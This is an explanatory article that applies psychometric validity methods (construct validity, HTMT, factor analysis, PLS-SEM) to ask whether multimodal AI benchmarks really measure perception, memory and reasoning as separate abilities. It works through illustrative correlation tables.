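# Do multimodal AI benchmarks measure perception, memory and reasoning as separate abilities?

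## What it means for a benchmark to measure separate abilities

A multimodal language model accepts images, and sometimes video or audio, as well as text. Most such models have three parts (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Benchmarks of Multimodal Large Language Models*). A vision encoder compresses the image into numerical features, and a projector converts those features into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted features together with the user's question and produces an answer piece by piece.

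Researchers use benchmarks to compare multimodal models. A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The questions belong to tasks, such as counting objects or reading charts, and the tasks are usually labelled with abilities such as perception, memory and reasoning. A sample question in *MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) asks how many apples are in a picture, and counting is usually labelled as perception. A memory question might show a photograph of a famous building and ask for its name. A reasoning question might show a circuit diagram and ask for the current through one resistor.

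Authors can give a group of tasks any name they like, so names such as "perception", "memory" and "reasoning" are no reason by themselves to expect different models to do well on different groups. A model may still have several abilities, as the names imply, and could be strong in one and weak in another.

### How the labels arose and multiplied

*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) sorts 14 subtasks into two groups, with ten under perception and four under cognition. It defines perception as recognising specific things about objects, such as their presence, number, position and colour. It defines cognition as combining what is perceived with the language model's knowledge to deduce a more complex answer. The four cognition subtasks are commonsense reasoning, arithmetic, translation and code. Fu and colleagues thought it "obvious" that perception is the premise of cognition.

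Their rankings of 30 models show how hard it is to interpret a split between perception and cognition. GPT-4V, OpenAI's multimodal model of the time, came first on cognition but only tenth on perception, which suggests that the two are separate abilities. But its ranks also varied within perception. It came first at reading text and at identifying film posters, ninth at judging position, and outside the top ten at recognising celebrities. If uneven ranks are evidence that perception differs from cognition, they are equally evidence that perception is several abilities, and we can't tell from one model's ranks which interpretation is right.

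MMBench groups abilities into three levels, with perception and reasoning at the top, six narrower abilities beneath them, and twenty still narrower ones at the bottom, each tested with at least 125 questions. Liu and colleagues justified the top level by arguing that humans both perceive and reason, that most real tasks draw on both, and that a general artificial intelligence should do both too. This is a decent argument for testing both, but it has no bearing on whether models' perception and reasoning scores will diverge.

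The number of labels then grew, as Xiong, Zou and colleagues (2025) recorded in *Aligning MLLM Benchmark With Human Preferences via Structural Equation Modeling*. SEED-Bench, a large multiple-choice benchmark, went from two dimensions and 12 tasks in August 2023 to six dimensions and 27 tasks in its second version that November. BLINK divides its 14 visual tasks into low, middle and high levels. Judging relative depth is a low-level task, and matching corresponding parts of different objects is a high-level one. MMT-Bench has 32 dimensions and 162 tasks. According to *MMT-Bench* (2024), the 32 dimensions came from brainstorming among all the co-authors, who then removed duplicates and kept the tasks they thought important. They admitted a subtask if it examined a basic multimodal capability, challenged current models and had publicly available test samples. None of these criteria requires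 a subtask to provide information that related subtasks do not.

Papers disagree about how many dimensions the same benchmark has. *MM-BigBench* (2023) lists 12 evaluation dimensions for SEED-Bench, while Xiong and colleagues list two, containing 12 tasks. They give MME four dimensions, although the MME paper names two abilities. Papers also classify the same task differently. MME treats counting objects as perception, but *MLLM-Bench* (2023), which sorts 42 capabilities into six cognitive levels, puts it on the third level, "Applying", two levels above perception. Benchmarks differ, too, in the third group they add to perception and reasoning. *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (2025) adds knowledge, and cites ConvBench, which adds creativity.

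All of these are heuristic groupings, in which the benchmark designers sorted the tasks by their own judgement. The alternative is a theory-driven grouping, which takes its categories from an existing theory of cognition. Xiong and colleagues, for example, built a benchmark around the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of development. A theory gives reasons to expect that certain tasks belong together. Researchers still have to check this against scores, which psychologists worked out how to do in the 1950s.

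### Constructs, and how to tell whether a test measures one

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of its construct. The paper addresses tests of attributes such as anxiety, which can't be checked against a single observation the way an employer can check an aptitude test against later job performance.

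In their worked example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that one quantity is no guide to the other.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also mind failing. The investigator then finds that the scores correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt thinking, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. They barely correlate with social class or career goals, which an ambition test should track. The investigator therefore keeps the anxiety interpretation and rejects the ambition one.

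When judging whether a benchmark measures separate abilities, absent correlations matter as much as present ones. Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the expected relations among constructs and between constructs and observations. They argued that without such a network, a claim to measure a construct is too loose to confirm or refute. They also thought validation should establish how far a test is valid, rather than simply conclude that it "is valid".

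Their definition is about people, and it may not apply to software. Freiesleben (2026) addresses this question in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. A rival account by the psychologist Denny Borsboom requires that the attribute exist and cause the scores. Freiesleben finds this hard to defend for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute rather than merely behave in ways that resemble it. He prefers the 1955 account, in which a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to observations, but he concedes that borrowing this network of relations from human psychology assumes that they carry over to a very different kind of system.

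What "perception" means depends on which of these accounts we use. On Freiesleben's reading, it is a coherent pattern of successes and failures that differs from other patterns. Someone who says that a model "can see but can't reason" usually means something closer to Borsboom's reading, which needs more evidence to support it.

### Agreement, distinctness and the effect of format

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this into a procedure. Convergent validity is evidence that tests of the same ability agree. Discriminant validity is evidence that tests of different abilities agree less than tests of the same one. Psychologists had long asked for convergent validity, but Campbell and Fiske insisted on discriminant validity too, because proposing a new construct implies that it differs from existing ones: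 "One cannot define without implying distinctions". A test can therefore fail by correlating too highly with a test of something else.

They also pointed out that every test combines a trait, which is what it is meant to measure, with a method, such as multiple choice, essay or rating by a friend. People differ in how they handle the method as well as in the trait, so two tests that use the same method will correlate partly for that reason. Correlation that comes from a shared format or source rather than a shared ability is called method variance. Detecting it requires at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods.

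In one of their examples, people answered questions about mechanical facts and electrical facts, each in a verbal and a pictorial version. This gives four tests and six correlations between them.

| What the two tests share | Correlations |
|---|---|
| Format only | 0.63 and 0.64 |
| Subject only | 0.61 and 0.51 |
| Neither | 0.49 and 0.45 |

Tests that shared only a format agreed slightly more than tests that shared only a subject, and tests that shared neither still agreed a good deal. The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that a general factor common to all four tests accounted for 61% of the systematic variance, format for about 21.5%, and the difference between mechanical and electrical content for about 11.5%. Campbell and Fiske left open whether the general factor reflected real technical competence, the multiple-choice layout and answer sheets that all four tests shared, or differences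 in how conscientiously people took them. Distinguishing these explanations would require more varied methods and more independent traits.

Most multimodal benchmarks test perception and reasoning in the same format. Every MMBench question is multiple choice, and every MME question is yes-or-no. So within either benchmark, no one can tell how much of the correlation between perception and reasoning scores comes from ability and how much from format. Campbell and Fiske called such data a fragment and complained that it hides how poor the measurement is.

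*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect of scoring format can be in AI systems. The team ran 53 language models on 56 general capability and safety benchmarks, with no special attention to images. For benchmarks labelled reasoning, comprehension or refusal (declining harmful requests), they predicted how strongly two benchmarks would correlate from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format. With three formats distinguished, both mattered, and format had about twice the weight of concept (0.275 against 0.138). When the team instead used just two formats, graded by another language model or not, the weight on format rose to 0.526 and the weight on concept fell to roughly zero. A multiple-choice refusal benchmark was closer to other multiple-choice benchmarks than to refusal benchmarks with free answers.

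The same study found that benchmarks labelled "knowledge" correlated about as highly with benchmarks labelled "reasoning" as benchmarks with the same label did with each other. Desai and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks do not distinguish the two concepts. They note that they did not first subtract a general level of model ability, which could have hidden a smaller difference between the two.

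### Three claims that correlations can blur

Models take the place of the human test-takers in the psychological studies. If perception and reasoning scores correlate at 0.9 across models, a researcher can predict a model's rank on one fairly well from its rank on the other. The correlation describes how models differ, but it doesn't directly show how any one of them arrives at an answer, or whether it uses the same internal mechanisms for both kinds of task.

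The result also depends on which models are in the sample. The open models that Desai and colleagues tested range from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and across so wide a range, large models tend to beat small ones at almost everything. A narrower sample could give lower correlations on the same tasks. Models also come in families that share training data and design, so 53 models amount to fewer than 53 independent cases. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole families when they estimated their uncertainty. They also dropped four benchmarks on which the best model hardly beat the median one, because a test that all the models pass cannot rank them.

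Two abilities can be highly correlated and still be distinct. Taller adults tend to be heavier, but a tape measure and a scale measure different things, and a person can gain ten kilos without growing taller. Campbell and Fiske give an example from psychology. When staff and teammates rated clinical psychology students, the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.82 for talkativeness and 0.71 for assertiveness. Across the two groups, neither trait correlated above 0.65 with any differently named trait. The traits overlap heavily, but they can still be distinguished in the ratings by comparing correlations within a label to correlations across labels. Later statistics such as the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) express that comparison as a single number.

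Models' scores on different abilities are also likely to correlate highly, whether or not the abilities are separate, because developers tend to improve many things at once. A single release may bring better encoders, a larger language model and more data. Abilities that depend on quite different parts of a system could therefore rise together from one generation to the next, as height and weight do in growing children.

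So it helps to keep three claims apart when someone says that a benchmark measures perception and reasoning separately:

1. *Scores separate across models.* The models that lead on the perception tasks are often different from the models that lead on the reasoning tasks.
2. *Abilities come apart within one model.* With the model held fixed, altering the task removes one difficulty and leaves the other. A model might fail a geometry problem that comes as a diagram and solve it when the same information comes as text.
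3. *The label describes what the tasks demand.* The perception questions really do require looking at the picture, and the reasoning questions really do require working something out.

Cronbach and Meehl already discussed three kinds of evidence about what a test measures. The first is correlations between tests, which help show whether people who do well on one also do well on another. The second is change within the same test-taker. They cite the psychologist Stanley Porteus, who found that patients did worse on his maze test after brain surgery but no worse on ordinary verbal tests, and took this as a sign that the maze measured planning. The third is what a task demands, which they recommend studying by watching people work. If observers of a mathematics test find that many errors come from misreading the question, a low score may reflect poor reading rather than weak mathematics.

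Benchmark developers partly check whether questions require the abilities they are meant to test. Liu and colleagues gave MMBench questions to language models without the pictures. If more than half of the models still answered a question correctly, a person inspected it and removed it if it was unsuitable. This check catches questions that can be answered without the picture, but it doesn't establish that the questions under "reasoning" require reasoning.

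None of the three claims implies another. Fu and colleagues remark that perception is the premise of cognition. If they are right, a model that misreads a chart will also fail every reasoning question about it, so perception and reasoning scores will rise and fall together across models. Yet the same model could still reason correctly about the chart if given its numbers in words, which would show that the two abilities are separate. Conversely, scores on two groups of tasks might separate cleanly because one group is multiple choice and the other calls for free answers, regardless of which abilities the tasks are labelled as testing.

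### Three meanings of "memory"

Benchmarks use the terms "perception" and "reasoning" in roughly similar ways, but they use "memory" for three different things. A result about one of these is no evidence about the others.

Memory sometimes means stored knowledge of the world. In the Piaget-based benchmark by Xiong and colleagues, the memory tasks include recognising landmarks and artworks, which a model can do only if it learned their names in training. Fu and colleagues had classed both tasks as perception, and MLLM-Bench also puts landmark recognition on its perception level. Others would call it knowledge. Each choice is defensible, because the task requires both perceiving what is in the picture and recalling its name.

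Elsewhere, memory means using earlier material in a long input. Xiong and colleagues sort existing benchmarks by ability and list MileBench, MuirBench, Mementos and MMIU under memory. All four test models on several images at once. Li and colleagues place the same four under perception and understanding, as tests of multi-image understanding. The images stay available in the model's context, the material it can draw on while answering, so the difficulty is in finding and relating the right ones. A model could do this very well without having learned to identify any landmarks.

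Psychologists use "working memory" to mean something different, the ability to hold a small amount of information in mind for a short time and operate on it, as when a person repeats a list of digits backwards. Freiesleben notes that the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used map of human abilities, treats working memory and long-term retrieval as separate, and discusses how reasoning relates to both. A model with the whole list of digits in its context is like a person reading them from a card. Testing a model with landmark photographs won't show whether anything in it corresponds to human working memory.

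Even in people, tests labelled as memory tests do not always agree. Campbell and Fiske rearranged data that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike had published in 1936, in which one memory test used names and faces and another used more abstract material. The two correlated at 0.31, no higher than the correlations between memory tests and tests of comprehension or vocabulary that used the other kind of content, one of which reached 0.35. Comprehension and vocabulary did better by the same standard, so memory had the weakest support as a separate ability in these data.

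### How often benchmark authors argue for validity

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how researchers who build language-model benchmarks handle these questions. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and 29 expert reviewers settled on 445 for close reading. Benchmarks that used images could qualify, but those that needed audio or video were excluded.

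Most authors (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the phenomenon has many possible definitions or no clear one. In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the authors treated the target as a composite of several abilities. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such components separately. The ability labels in multimodal benchmarks attempt to do this, which makes it more important to know whether the scores reflect separate abilities.

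Evidence for construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the articles. The standard was generous, since authors could meet it by suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones did. Comparisons with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, the natural starting point for convergent validity, appeared in 35.2%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. These percentages are somewhat uncertain, because two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately (an average of 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without going through a conference, so it doesn't show whether those benchmarks follow better practice.

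## How separability is calculated from a table of model scores

Researchers use a table of scores to calculate whether scores separate across models. Each row is a model, each column is a task, and each cell holds a score, such as the percentage of questions the model answered correctly. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built such a table from 60 language models and 44 text tasks.

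An analyst first standardises each task's column of scores by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The correlation between two tasks is then the average, across models, of the product of their standardised scores. The correlations for every pair of tasks form the correlation matrix, and most of the statistics below can be calculated from this matrix alone. Standardising removes each task's average score, so the matrix cannot show whether models are worse at memory than at perception. If every model scored 20 points lower on every memory task, the correlations would stay the same.

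Suppose a benchmark has six tasks, two under each of three labels, with these made-up correlations across models:

| | Perception | Memory | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Memory | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Reasoning | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Each diagonal cell gives the correlation between the two tasks that share a label. Every other cell gives the correlation between any task under one label and any task under the other. The two perception tasks correlate much more strongly with each other (0.80) than with the reasoning tasks (0.56). The two memory tasks correlate slightly less with each other (0.60) than with the other tasks, so by Campbell and Fiske's standard, memory looks doubtful as a separate ability. With 44 tasks there are 946 correlations, too many to inspect this way, so researchers use summary statistics, which can give very different impressions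 of the same table.

### Principal components and the strength of the first one

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of task scores that varies most across models, with the squared weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first component. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with all earlier components, and there are as many components as tasks. The variance of each component is its eigenvalue. In the example, the six standardised tasks have a total variance of 6, and the eigenvalues are 4.19, 0.69, 0.40, 0.33, 0.20 and 0.20.

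The first component therefore explains 70% of the variance. All six tasks have correlations with it between 0.83 and 0.85, so it is close to a plain average of the task scores. A single number per model captures most of the differences between these models, which is what people usually mean by saying a benchmark has a strong general factor.

The second component accounts for 11% of the variance. It correlates at 0.44 with both perception tasks, at −0.38 with both reasoning tasks and at about −0.06 with the memory tasks. A model scores high on it if it is better at perception, relative to reasoning, than most models are. The scores therefore still distinguish perception from reasoning, but this distinction is small compared with the differences in overall performance.

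Whether an analyst reports this second component depends on the rule for how many components to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps those with an eigenvalue above 1, because they carry more variance than a single task. Here it keeps only one. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule but also required the retained factors to cover 85% of the variance. In the example, the 85% requirement alone would keep three components, which together reach 88%. These three don't support the three labels, because the third component is just the difference between the two memory tasks.

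Parallel analysis guards against mistaking noise for an ability by replacing the eigenvalue cutoff of 1 with one based on random data. A computer generates many tables of random numbers with the same number of models and tasks as the real table, and the analyst keeps only components whose eigenvalues exceed those from the random tables. This is better than a cutoff of 1 because chance alone produces eigenvalues above 1. With six unrelated tasks, the largest eigenvalue averages about 1.4 for 100 models and about 1.9 for 20 models.

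It also keeps only one component in the example, but this is weaker evidence against a second ability when there is a strong general factor, which makes any other component hard to retain, even a real one. The first component accounts for 4.19 of the 6 units of variance, leaving 1.81 for the other five. With 100 models, the second random eigenvalue averages about 1.2, so a second real component would need about two thirds of the remaining variance to be retained.

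### Factor analysis, and why the general factor is partly a choice of axes

Principal components summarise all the variance in the scores, including variance specific to one task. Factor analysis separates the variance that tasks share from the variance specific to each task. It models each task score as a weighted sum of a few latent variables, called factors, plus a remainder specific to that task. The weights are called loadings. The share of a task's variance that the factors explain is its communality, and the rest is its uniqueness. Maimon and colleagues preferred factor analysis because an idiosyncratic task with high variance can dominate a principal component.

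The analysis is exploratory when the analyst chooses only the number of factors and lets every task load on all of them. The loadings then have no unique solution. An analyst can rotate the factors, as one might rotate the axes of a map, without changing any of the correlations they imply. With two factors, the example can be written in either of these ways:

| Tasks | General factor | Contrast factor | Perception factor | Reasoning factor |
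|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Memory | 0.78 | −0.06 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Reasoning | 0.82 | −0.35 | 0 | 0.89 |

In the first version (the left pair of columns), the two factors are uncorrelated. One is a general ability, and the other is a tilt towards perception or towards reasoning. In the second version, the factors are two abilities that correlate at 0.70, and the memory tasks draw on both. Both versions imply the same correlations, which match the original table to within 0.01.

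So "there is one dominant general ability" and "perception and reasoning are partly separate abilities" can both be true of the same scores. They describe the same numbers using different axes, so more data of the same kind would not settle which to prefer. Someone choosing a model for general use might reasonably want the first description, while someone who needs good perception but not reasoning would want the second. The usual settings can also hide this choice, because a rotation that keeps factors uncorrelated, such as Varimax, which Maimon and colleagues discuss, cannot produce the second description.

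### Agreement within a label

Convergent validity requires that tasks with the same label agree. Three common measures are the loadings, Cronbach's alpha and the average variance extracted (AVE).

Cronbach's alpha estimates how much of the variance in the total score is consistent rather than random. For k tasks, it is k/(k − 1) × (1 − the sum of the task variances/the variance of the total score). If the tasks are standardised and have an average correlation of r, this simplifies to kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). Average variance extracted (AVE) is the average squared loading of a label's tasks on that label's factor, which is the share of the tasks' variance that the factor explains. If both tasks under a label load equally, each squared loading equals the correlation between them.

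| | Perception | Memory | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Loading of each task | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| AVE | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Hair and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Least Squares Structural Equation Modeling (PLS-SEM) Using R*, recommend loadings above 0.708, because at that level the factor explains about half the variance in a task's scores. They call reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.90 satisfactory to good, and treat values above 0.90 as a sign that the tasks repeat one another. The usual minimum for average variance extracted (AVE) is 0.50.

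All three labels pass, including memory, even though the memory tasks agree better with tasks under the other labels than with each other. Each of these measures compares only tasks that share a label. A high alpha also doesn't show that the tasks measure one thing, because alpha rises with the number of tasks as well as with how well they agree. With all six tasks under a single label, alpha is 0.91, higher than for any of the three labels.

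Alpha also assumes that every task under a label is equally related to the ability. It tends to understate reliability when the loadings differ, so researchers often report composite reliability too. To calculate composite reliability, add up the loadings and square the total, then divide that square by the sum of the square and the tasks' total leftover variance. When the loadings are equal, as they are here, composite reliability equals alpha.

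### HTMT: agreement across labels relative to agreement within them

The usual measure of discriminant validity is the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT):

HTMT = mean correlation between the two groups/√(mean correlation within group 1 × mean correlation within group 2)

For the three pairs of labels this gives:

- Perception and memory: 0.62/√(0.80 × 0.60) = 0.89
- Perception and reasoning: 0.56/√(0.80 × 0.80) = 0.70
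- Memory and reasoning: 0.66/√(0.60 × 0.80) = 0.95

HTMT estimates what the correlation between two abilities would be if the tasks measured them without error. A value near 1 means that the two labels rank models in the same way. *HTMT2* (Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler, 2021) reports that researchers commonly use 0.85 as a strict limit and 0.90 as a lenient one. Perception and reasoning are distinct under both limits, perception and memory only under the lenient one, and memory and reasoning under neither. Unlike a true correlation, HTMT can exceed 1, which happens when tasks correlate more strongly across labels than within them. This suggests that the grouping is wrong or the sample is too small.

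The limits are conventions, and a statistical test can give a different result. In an example from Roemer and colleagues, the mean correlation is 0.5 between groups and 0.7 and 0.4 within them. HTMT is 0.945, which fails both limits. They then resampled the data 999 times to form a 90% interval. Its upper end was 0.99, which is below 1, so the test counts the two constructs as distinct. The test only checks whether two abilities are less than perfectly correlated, and with enough models even a trivial difference will pass. The size of the ratio seems more useful for deciding whether a benchmark should report two scores.

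HTMT, like alpha, assumes equal loadings. Roemer and colleagues show that it becomes biased as the loadings within a label grow more uneven. Their HTMT2 corrects this by using geometric means throughout, which requires all the correlations to be positive. In the six-task example the two versions agree because the tasks under each label are interchangeable. A bigger problem with two tasks per label is that each within-group "mean" is a single correlation, so one unusual task can change the ratio a lot.

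The separability score also depends on the formula used. Xiong and colleagues, who built the Piaget-based benchmark, print a version that divides by the average correlation within the first group only, so the score changes with the order of the groups. For perception and memory, it is 0.78 with perception first and 1.03 with memory first.

### VIF: how far other tasks predict a task

The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures how redundant a task is with the other tasks. The analyst predicts the task's scores from the other tasks' scores by linear regression, takes the share of variance explained (R²), and computes VIF = 1/(1 − R²). A VIF of 1 means the other tasks explain none of the variance in this task's scores, and a VIF of 5 means they explain 80% of it. Many researchers, including Xiong and colleagues, treat values above 5 as a problem, and some are concerned at 3.

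In the example, the other five tasks explain 68% of the variance in scores on each perception task, 57% on each memory task and 69% on each reasoning task. The corresponding variance inflation factors (VIFs) are 3.1, 2.3 and 3.2. The VIFs fall to 2.8, 1.6 and 2.8 if the regression uses only the other task with the same label. A report of VIFs should state which tasks went into the regression, because a regression that uses only tasks with the same label cannot detect overlap between labels.

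A low VIF shows that a task adds information, but not that the information concerns a separate ability. Memory has the lowest VIF but also the worst HTMT values. Its tasks are hard to predict from the others because more of their variance is specific to each task. A column of random numbers would have an even lower VIF, close to 1.

### Testing a structure chosen in advance

In exploratory factor analysis the loadings come out of the data. In confirmatory factor analysis the analyst decides beforehand which tasks load on which factors, and tests whether that structure can reproduce the correlations. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, write the implied matrix as

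Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + E

Here Λ holds the loadings, Φ the correlations among the factors, and E the variance left over in each task. Software adjusts the free values until Σ is as close as possible to the observed matrix. The analyst fixes a loading at zero to specify that a task does not depend directly on a factor.

Hardy and colleagues compare six structures for a set of text benchmarks, which cover most of the positions one could take about perception, memory and reasoning:

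- One general factor explains everything that tasks share.
- Each benchmark has its own factor, and the factors are unrelated.
- Each has its own factor, and the factors correlate freely.
- In a second-order model, the factors correlate because a general factor lies behind them.
- In a bifactor model, each task loads directly on a general factor and also on a specific one, and all the factors are uncorrelated.
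- In a correlated bifactor model, the specific factors may still correlate after the general factor has been removed.

Fitting one general factor to the six-task example gives every task a loading of about 0.8. The model predicts a correlation of 0.62 between the two perception tasks, where the table has 0.80, and 0.64 between perception and reasoning, where the table has 0.56. Whether this is a good fit depends on the measure. The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR), roughly the typical error in the predicted correlations, is 0.06, inside the customary limit of 0.08. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which measures misfit relative to the model's degrees of freedom, is above 0.2 with 100 models, far outside that limit. When tasks are this closely correlated, little variance is left unexplained, so even modest errors produce a high RMSEA.

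A model with three factors, one per label, cannot reproduce the table exactly. Its factors would need to correlate at the HTMT values of 0.89, 0.70 and 0.95, which is impossible for any three variables. Memory is so close to both perception and reasoning that those two must correlate with each other at 0.72 or more, above their HTMT value of 0.70. Software would report an inadmissible solution or shift the estimates a little. This happens because memory is almost exactly a blend of the other two, which is also why two factors were enough earlier. Two factors describe these correlations best, although the benchmark has three labels and Kaiser's rule gives one factor.

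More flexible structures nearly always fit better, because they can also fit chance patterns in the data. Hardy and colleagues use two checks that would also suit multimodal benchmarks. They test whether a structure predicts answers held out of the fitting, and they refit it after randomly reassigning questions to benchmarks. If the structure fits nearly as well with random benchmark labels as with the real ones, the real labels explain little.

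Structural equation modelling adds relations among the latent variables, such as an arrow from perception to reasoning. The analyst chooses the arrow's direction, and a model with the arrow reversed often fits equally well. The covariance-based form estimates all the parameters together by matching the correlation matrix, as confirmatory factor analysis does. The partial-least-squares form (PLS-SEM) estimates them differently, which matters for benchmarks.

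### Do abilities cause scores, or do scores make up abilities?

In a reflective model, the ability causes the scores. If an AI model's perception improves, all its perception scores should rise, apart from noise. The tasks are interchangeable samples of the same ability, so their scores should correlate highly, and dropping one task does little harm.

A formative model assumes that the scores make up the ability, as event scores make up a decathlon total. Running and throwing scores don't have to correlate, and removing the javelin changes what the total means. A benchmark author is using a formative model if they define "perception" as counting plus text reading plus colour recognition because users need all three.

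A correlation of 0.80 between two perception tasks therefore supports a reflective model, because it raises alpha and AVE. In a formative model, the same correlation raises the VIF and means that the second task adds little. Loadings, alpha, composite reliability, AVE and HTMT apply to reflective models. For formative models, researchers examine the weight of each task, the VIFs among the tasks, and whether the total correlates with an independent measure of the same ability.

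Roemer and colleagues warn that correlations among formative indicators give no information about discriminant validity. Xiong and colleagues describe their benchmark model as formative, on the grounds that an ability "emerges from the aggregation of task-level outcomes", but they assess it with loadings, alpha, AVE and HTMT. Their labels might still be distinct, but the HTMT values support that only if one treats the abilities as reflective.

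In the six-task example, if each ability is the average of its tasks, the correlations are 0.73 between perception and memory, 0.62 between perception and reasoning, and 0.78 between memory and reasoning. HTMT gave 0.89, 0.70 and 0.95 for the same pairs. HTMT is higher because it removes disagreement between tasks with the same label as error, while an average keeps it as part of the ability. *Why researchers should be cautious about using PLS-SEM* (Henseler, Schuberth and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar case, in which two composites, each made of three indicators, correlate at 0.70 and HTMT is 0.93.

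PLS-SEM always builds such composites. In the version Xiong and colleagues describe, the algorithm first computes a composite score for each label by weighting its tasks equally. It then makes a second estimate of each label's score from the composites of the labels connected to it, reweights each task by its relation to that estimate, and repeats the process until the weights barely change. Each composite contains the random error of its own tasks, so a task correlates with the composite partly because the task's own score is included in it.

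This inflates the loadings, especially when there are few tasks. In the example, the memory loadings rise from 0.77 to 0.89 and memory's AVE rises from 0.60 to 0.80. With two equally weighted tasks that correlate at r, AVE becomes (1 + r)/2. Two tasks that correlate at only 0.10 would have an AVE of 0.55, which passes the 0.50 minimum.

Statisticians disagree about how serious this is. Henseler and colleagues think PLS-SEM is unsuitable for reflective models. In their simulated marketing study, a sales tactic had a true effect of 0.15 on buyers' intentions, but PLS-SEM estimated a negative effect. Guenther, Guenther and colleagues (2025), in *PLS-SEM and reflective constructs*, reply that whether a construct is reflective is a theoretical decision, separate from the choice of software. They point out that HTMT and alpha don't use the loadings, so both are the same under PLS-SEM and factor-based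 methods. They estimate that PLS-SEM inflates loadings by roughly 0.05 to 0.10, and cite simulations in which factor-based methods applied to composite data had up to 11 times the bias of PLS-SEM applied to factor data.

Guenther and colleagues are right that the choice of software doesn't affect HTMT, which tests whether labels are distinct. Their reassurance about loadings and AVE applies less well to benchmarks, because it rests partly on published marketing studies that averaged 3.85 indicators per construct, whereas a benchmark label may have only two tasks left after pruning. Even PLS-SEM's defenders accept that AVE is useless with so few indicators.

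### Noise, ceilings and the choice of models

The correlations depend on how many questions each task has, how hard the questions are, and which models are in the table.

Noise lowers the observed correlation between two tasks, which equals the true correlation multiplied by √(reliability of task 1 × reliability of task 2). Reliability is the share of a task's score variance that is not noise. A model with a true accuracy of 70% will typically be off by about 8 percentage points on a 30-question task and about 4 on a 125-question task. If true scores vary across models with a standard deviation of 10 points, reliability is about 0.59 for the 30-question task and 0.86 for the 125-question task. If two tasks have a true correlation of 0.90, their observed correlation would be about 0.53 with 30 questions each and 0.77 with 125 each.

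Noise can make a general factor look weaker than it is. If noise cuts every correlation in the six-task example by a fifth, the first component falls from 70% of the variance to 59%, although the abilities haven't changed. HTMT stays the same because its numerator and denominator shrink by the same proportion. But method variance within a label does distort HTMT, making labels look more separate than they are. If 0.10 of the 0.80 correlation within perception and within reasoning came from format, HTMT without that contribution would be 0.56/0.70 = 0.80 instead of 0.70.

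Ceiling effects arise when a task is too easy to distinguish the better models. The table below gives percentage scores for six imaginary models on one task and on two versions of another.

| Model | Task A | Task B, hard version | Task B, easy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 42 | 80 |
| 2 | 50 | 48 | 92 |
| 3 | 60 | 63 | 98 |
| 4 | 70 | 67 | 99 |
| 5 | 80 | 82 | 99 |
| 6 | 90 | 88 | 98 |

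Task A correlates at 0.99 with the hard version of B and at 0.80 with the easy one. Among the best four models, the correlation is 0.98 with the hard version and zero with the easy one. Someone who saw only those four models and the easy version might conclude that A and B measure unrelated abilities. Questions that nearly every model fails cause the same problem. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency*, a textbook chapter on test design, measures the information in a question as P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of answering correctly. A question with P = 0.5 gives 25 times as much information as one with P = 0.99. Ceilings can also create false factors. If the perception tasks are all easy and the reasoning tasks all hard, the perception tasks distinguish among weak models and the reasoning tasks among strong ones, so the tasks may split into two factors because of difficulty alone.

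The range of models has the largest effect on the question of separability. Take the version of the example with a general factor and a contrast between perception and reasoning. Keep the tasks, the contrast and the noise fixed, and change only how widely the models vary in general ability:

| Spread of general ability | Correlation of the two perception tasks | Correlation of perception with reasoning | HTMT |
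|---|---|---|---|
| Half as wide | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| As in the example | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Twice as wide | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The same tasks measure almost unrelated abilities in a narrow group of models, but in a broad group their HTMT exceeds the 0.90 limit for treating abilities as separate. HTMT corrects for random noise but not for the range of models tested. A claim that a benchmark's labels are distinct therefore makes little sense unless it names a population of models. Comparing a few leading models, which is what most buyers care about, could show real differences between perception and reasoning that a leaderboard with models of every size would hide.

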